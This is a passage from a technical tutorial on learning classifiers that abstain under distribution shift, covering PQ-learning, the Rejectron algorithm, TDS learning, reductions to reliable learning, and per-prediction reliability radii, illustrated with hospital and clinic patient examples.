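The second condition limits refusals only among the old patients, because the learner may have to refuse all the new ones if the clinic's patients have nothing in common with the hospital's. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the refused share under $Q$ is at most the refused share under $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If 80% of the clinic's patients follow the hospital's distribution and 20% belong to a group it has never seen, the learner refuses at most 20% plus $\varepsilon$.

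The first condition limits joint error, so it is a weak guarantee when coverage is low. With $\varepsilon$ = 5% and 10% coverage at the clinic, half of the predictions there could be wrong. The hospital can measure coverage on the clinic's unlabelled records, and should do so before relying on the guarantee.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that fit the old patients equally well but disagree about many new ones:

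1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the training patients.
2. Among all classifiers in the class that agree with $h$ on every training patient, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most accepted test patients.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test patients, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the earlier example with one laboratory value, the records placed the cut-off between 41.2 and 43.1. Suppose $h$ uses 42, $\varepsilon$ is 5%, and 20% of the clinic's patients have values between 41.2 and 42, while 30% have values between 42 and 43.1. A cut-off just below 43.1 also fits the records but disagrees with $h$ on the 30%, so the algorithm refuses that interval. It then refuses the other 20% because a cut-off just above 41.2 fits the records too and disagrees with $h$ there. The classifier now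 refuses half of the clinic's patients, but only 1.9% of the hospital's own.

If only 1% of the clinic's patients came from each interval, Rejectron would stop immediately and answer everyone, while the unanimity rule would still refuse the whole gap. Rejectron avoids the collapse in coverage by refusing disputed inputs only where test patients are concentrated.

The error bound holds because the true classifier is one of the candidates in step 2. It agrees with $h$ on every training patient, so if the selector accepted more than an $\varepsilon$ fraction of the test patients and $h$ was wrong about them, the algorithm would not have stopped. The bound on refusals holds because the algorithm never refuses a training patient and runs for fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, since each round refuses more than an $\varepsilon$ fraction of the test patients. The small number of rounds keeps the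 refused region simple enough that, if it contains no training patients, it will contain few new patients from the same distribution.

With $n$ training patients, $n$ test patients and a class of VC dimension $d$, the refused share under $P$ is at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

and the joint error under $Q$ is at most $2\varepsilon^*$. For halfspaces with 50 measurements, a million patients of each kind and 95% confidence, the bounds are 7.7% for refusals and 15.4% for errors. Without a shift, an ordinary learner's error shrinks roughly as $d/n$ rather than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, so halving the bound takes about four times as many patients.

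A similar guarantee covers a batch of test inputs that an adversary picks after seeing the training data, the classifier and the algorithm's code. The hospital must still collect the batch before it answers, so it cannot give immediate predictions. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter could instead review each day's images afterwards.

Label noise weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier errs on a share $\nu$ of each group, no learner can always keep both its error rate and its refusal rate below about $\sqrt{\nu}$. An unavoidable error rate of 1% can therefore lead to an error or refusal rate of around 10%.

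Refusals can also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ-learning to classify gender from photographs, a task on which commercial systems were highly inaccurate for darker-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

### Why PQ-learning and reliable learning are equally hard

Step 2 of Rejectron is an agnostic learning problem even when every label is correct. To solve it, Goldwasser and colleagues build an artificial dataset with $n+1$ copies of each training patient, labeled with $h$'s prediction, and one copy of each accepted test patient, labeled with the opposite of $h$'s prediction. They then need the classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset, which is computationally hard to find for halfspaces.

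Kalai and Kanade showed that a positive-reliable learner, which avoids false positives, can replace the agnostic one, together with its mirror image, a negative-reliable learner. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a classifier $c$ and divides all patients into those for whom it predicts failure and those for whom it predicts success. For the predicted failures, it then repeats these steps:

1. Build a dataset in which half the examples are past patients with their true labels and half are new patients that the algorithm still accepts, all labelled 1.
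2. Run the positive-reliable learner on this dataset. The past patients in it are labelled 0 except where $c$ was wrong about them, which is rare, so a region with almost no false positives contains few past patients.
3. Refuse that region. Stop when it contains only a small share of the remaining new patients.

The true classifier $f$ has no false positives on this dataset, so the learner has to do nearly as well as $f$. Among the new patients, $f$ selects exactly those for whom $c$ wrongly predicts failure. While many of these patients remain, the learner must find a sizeable region to refuse. With $\varepsilon$ = 5%, this takes at most about 120 rounds, and each round needs a reliable learner accurate to about 0.02%. The algorithm treats the predicted successes the same way, using the negative-reliable learner.

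The division by prediction is necessary. Suppose the class is homogeneous halfspaces, past patients are all at $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and new ones also appear at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The old labels don't determine the labels at the two new positions, so the learner must refuse them. But a line through the origin separates opposite points, so no homogeneous halfspace contains both new positions and neither old one. After the division, each part contains one old position and one new one, which such a line can separate.

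The reverse reduction turns a PQ-learner into a positive-reliable learner. Given data with arbitrary labels, it gives the PQ-learner the examples labeled 0 as training data and the examples labeled 1, without their labels, as test data. The best classifier with no false positives predicts 0 on every example labeled 0, so it can serve as the true classifier. The reduction predicts 0 where the PQ-learner predicts 0, and 1 where the PQ-learner predicts 1 or refuses. It has few false positives because the PQ-learner refuses few examples labeled 0 and can also keep its errors on them low. The PQ-learner also makes few errors on the examples labeled 1, so the reduction misses few of those that the best classifier correctly labels 1.

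PQ-learning is therefore as hard as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors. Both fall between ordinary learning from clean labels and agnostic learning in difficulty. A PQ-learner for conjunctions would also learn DNF formulas.

Parity rules are probably hard to learn agnostically, but they have a simple PQ-learner that combines past records and their labels. If 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, their combination 101 must have label 1. The learner labels every record it can build this way and refuses the rest.

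These reductions need a learner that works for every input distribution, because the artificial datasets mix old and new patients. The fast reliable learner for Gaussian halfspaces therefore doesn't give a PQ-learner, even if the hospital's own patients follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a coarser form of refusal, called TDS learning. The learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and returns a classifier with error at most $\varepsilon$ on the test distribution. It must accept, with high probability, if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, but it may reject if the distributions differ even slightly.

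Suppose the hospital uses two Gaussian measurements and knows the angle of the boundary line through the centre to within one degree either way. The uncertain region is two opposite wedges, which contain 1.1% of its own patients. If 1.5% of the clinic's patients fall in the wedges, the hospital can accept the test set with an error of at most 1.5%. If 30% do, it rejects the whole test set, including the 70% of patients whose outcomes it could predict with confidence.

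Here the hospital could just as easily refuse only the patients in the wedges, which is a form of PQ-learning. TDS learning has an advantage when the boundary may lie far from the centre. Nearly all training patients then have the same label, and locating the boundary can take exponentially many examples. The TDS algorithm instead predicts the common label for everyone and checks that few test patients can lie beyond the boundary, wherever it is.

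It does so by comparing the test patients' moments with those of a Gaussian. For example, if the average fourth power of every score is 3, at most $3/5^4$, or about 0.5%, of patients can have a score above 5 in any given direction. Moments of order about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ are enough, so the algorithm learns all halfspaces from clean labels in time

$$d^{\,O(\log 1/\varepsilon)},$$

where $d$ is now the number of measurements.

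Checking for a distribution shift can be much harder than learning when there is none. In a monotone rule, adding a feature never turns a predicted success into a failure. Learning such rules on $d$ uniformly distributed yes-or-no features takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps, ignoring logarithms and constants, but Klivans and colleagues prove that every TDS learner for them needs time exponential in $d$.

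The difficulty of TDS learning for halfspaces with arbitrary training distributions remained open until 2026, when Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that TDS learning is as hard as PQ-learning for every class. A TDS learner that rejects a set of $m$ test patients can tell them from $m$ training patients. If we replace the training patients with the test patients one at a time, at least one replacement must change the probability of acceptance by an amount proportional to $1/m$. The learner can therefore tell a single test patient from a training patient slightly better than chance.

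The algorithm uses many such weak tests to sort patients into regions. In some regions the TDS learner accepts, so its classifier is safe to use. Other regions contain almost only new patients, whom the algorithm refuses, or almost only old ones, where wrong predictions hardly affect the error on new patients. The reduction runs in polynomial time, but the number of successive tests grows as $m^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is about 4.6 million for 1,000 patients and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, ignoring constant factors.

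An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every training distribution would therefore also learn DNF formulas. This remains true even if no patient lies very close to the boundary.

### The best current bounds

When the training distribution is known, it is often feasible to decide separately for each input whether to refuse it. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms for this in 2024, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improved on them. Both methods require sandwiching polynomials, one never above the true classifier and one never below it. The 2024 algorithms need the average squared gap between the two polynomials to be small, while the 2026 method needs only a small average gap, which polynomials of much lower degree can often achieve.

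Their algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. It then looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average is much larger over the accepted test patients than over the training patients, counting only patients who share one of the two predictions. It refuses everyone for whom the polynomial exceeds a threshold, then repeats the search. Each step removes a much larger share of the test patients than of the training patients.

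The algorithm looks only for places where new patients are far more common than old ones, so the accepted test patients don't have to resemble the training population as a whole. For example, if the hospital's patients are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the clinic's from 0 to 1, the two averages differ, but there is no reason to refuse anyone.

For DNF formulas with $s$ terms and uniformly distributed yes-or-no features, the running time at a fixed error and refusal rate falls from $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. No earlier bound covered rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces under any log-concave training distribution, a family that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions over balls. The running time in that case is now polynomial in $d$.

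The guarantee also allows noisy labels. Take the classifier with the lowest sum of training and test errors, and call these errors $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$. If $\rho$ is the permitted share of refusals under $P$, the joint error on the test distribution is at most

$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \text{opt}_{\text{train}}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

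where $\text{opt}_{\text{train}}$ is the lowest training error in the class. If all three errors are 1%, the bound is 11% plus $\varepsilon$ with 20% refusals, and 21% plus $\varepsilon$ with 10%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this the sharpest known dependence on these errors.

The table compares the two forms of refusal for halfspaces with clean labels.

| Training inputs | Rejecting the whole test set | Refusing input by input |
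|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | as hard as learning DNF formulas, or harder | as hard as learning DNF formulas, or harder |
| Gaussian, homogeneous halfspaces | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Gaussian, any threshold | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ | with sandwiching polynomials, an exponent of at least about $1/(\varepsilon\rho)^2$ |
| Any distribution, with label queries | polynomial time | polynomial time |

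In the third row, when $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ are both 10%, the exponents are about 2.3 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Both bounds are polynomial for a fixed error, but the second is useless in practice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that some fast TDS algorithms have no PQ version yet, and leave open whether sandwiching polynomials are necessary.

The last row comes from the 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues, who let the learner, before it sees the test set, ask for the label of any input it invents. For a homogeneous halfspace, the learner asks for the labels of random Gaussian inputs, and the average difference between successes and failures points towards the hidden direction. It then answers only for patients clearly on one side of the estimated boundary. If too many patients lie close to the boundary, it rescales the data so that a reasonable share lies farther away, answers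 for those, and repeats this on the rest. With 50 measurements and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, this takes about 1,000 rounds.

With high probability, every accepted prediction is correct, whatever the test distribution. Earlier researchers proved that such a guarantee takes exponentially many queries, but their proof covers only queries within a ball of limited size. To get this guarantee, a hospital would need reliable answers about invented patients, some with measurements far outside anything a doctor has seen.

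Other papers extend the approach beyond classification. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a polynomial-time TDS algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies selective prediction to systems that imitate an expert in a changed environment.

### Guarantees for single predictions

The guarantees in PQ and TDS learning hold on average over the test distribution. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) instead gives a guarantee for each prediction. Its learner either abstains or returns a prediction with a reliability radius. If the class contains the true classifier and an attacker has moved the patient's record by less than the radius, the prediction matches the label of the original record. Earlier work on certified robustness guaranteed only that such an attack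 wouldn't change the prediction, which is true even of a classifier that always predicts 1.

By the unanimity rule, the largest possible radius is the distance from the record to the nearest input on which two consistent classifiers disagree, provided that all inputs within that distance have the same label. This condition always holds for halfspaces, because every path between a success and a failure passes through inputs on which consistent classifiers disagree.

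Suppose patients have two measurements, weight and blood pressure, in standard units. The training data show that the boundary passes through the centre and lies within 5 degrees of the weight axis on either side. A patient at distance $r$ from the centre and angle $\theta$ above the weight axis, with $\theta$ between 5 and 90 degrees, has a radius of $r\sin(\theta - 5°)$.

| Distance from the centre | Angle above the weight axis | Reliability radius |
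|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3° | none (refused) |
| 2 | 11° | 0.21 |
| 2 | 35° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 35° | 0.50 |

The region with a radius of at least 0.5 is the unanimous region minus a strip of width 0.5 along its edges. If the hospital wants the correct label for the record it receives, altered or not, it doesn't need to remove the strip, because every unanimous prediction is correct.

Balcan and colleagues also bound the share of patients who would keep a given radius after an attack. For homogeneous halfspaces and log-concave inputs with mean zero and unit variance in every direction, the share that keeps radius $b$ after an attack of size $a$ is at least $1 - 2(a+b)$, minus a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, the bound is 60% before subtracting that term. If the inputs are Gaussian and the boundary is known exactly, the true share is about 84%.

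The number of examples required is polynomial in the number of measurements, although unanimity can require exponentially many for halfspaces in a ball. The exponential bound relies on boundaries that cut off a small piece of the ball near its surface, which a boundary through the centre can't do.

A change in distribution leaves unanimous predictions correct but can reduce coverage. Balcan and colleagues measure the effect with a coefficient $\Theta$. They take all classifiers that differ from the true one on at most a share $r$ of the old patients, find the share of new patients on whom any of them disagree, and divide it by $r$. The largest such ratio for $r$ above $\varepsilon$ is $\Theta$. With on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ training examples, where $d$ is again the VC dimension, expected coverage on the new patients is at least

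$$1 - \Theta\varepsilon - \delta.$$

Suppose the hospital's patients are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the true cut-off is 42. Classifiers that differ from it on at most 1% of these patients have cut-offs between 41 and 43. That range contains 2% of the hospital's patients, so $\Theta$ is 2 without a shift. If the clinic's patients are spread evenly between 40 and 44, the range from 41 to 43 contains half of them, and $\Theta$ is 50. With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, guaranteed coverage falls from 98% to 50%, ignoring $\delta$. The hospital can't compute $\Theta$ without knowing the true cut-off, but it can run the unanimity test on the clinic's unlabelled records and count the refusals.
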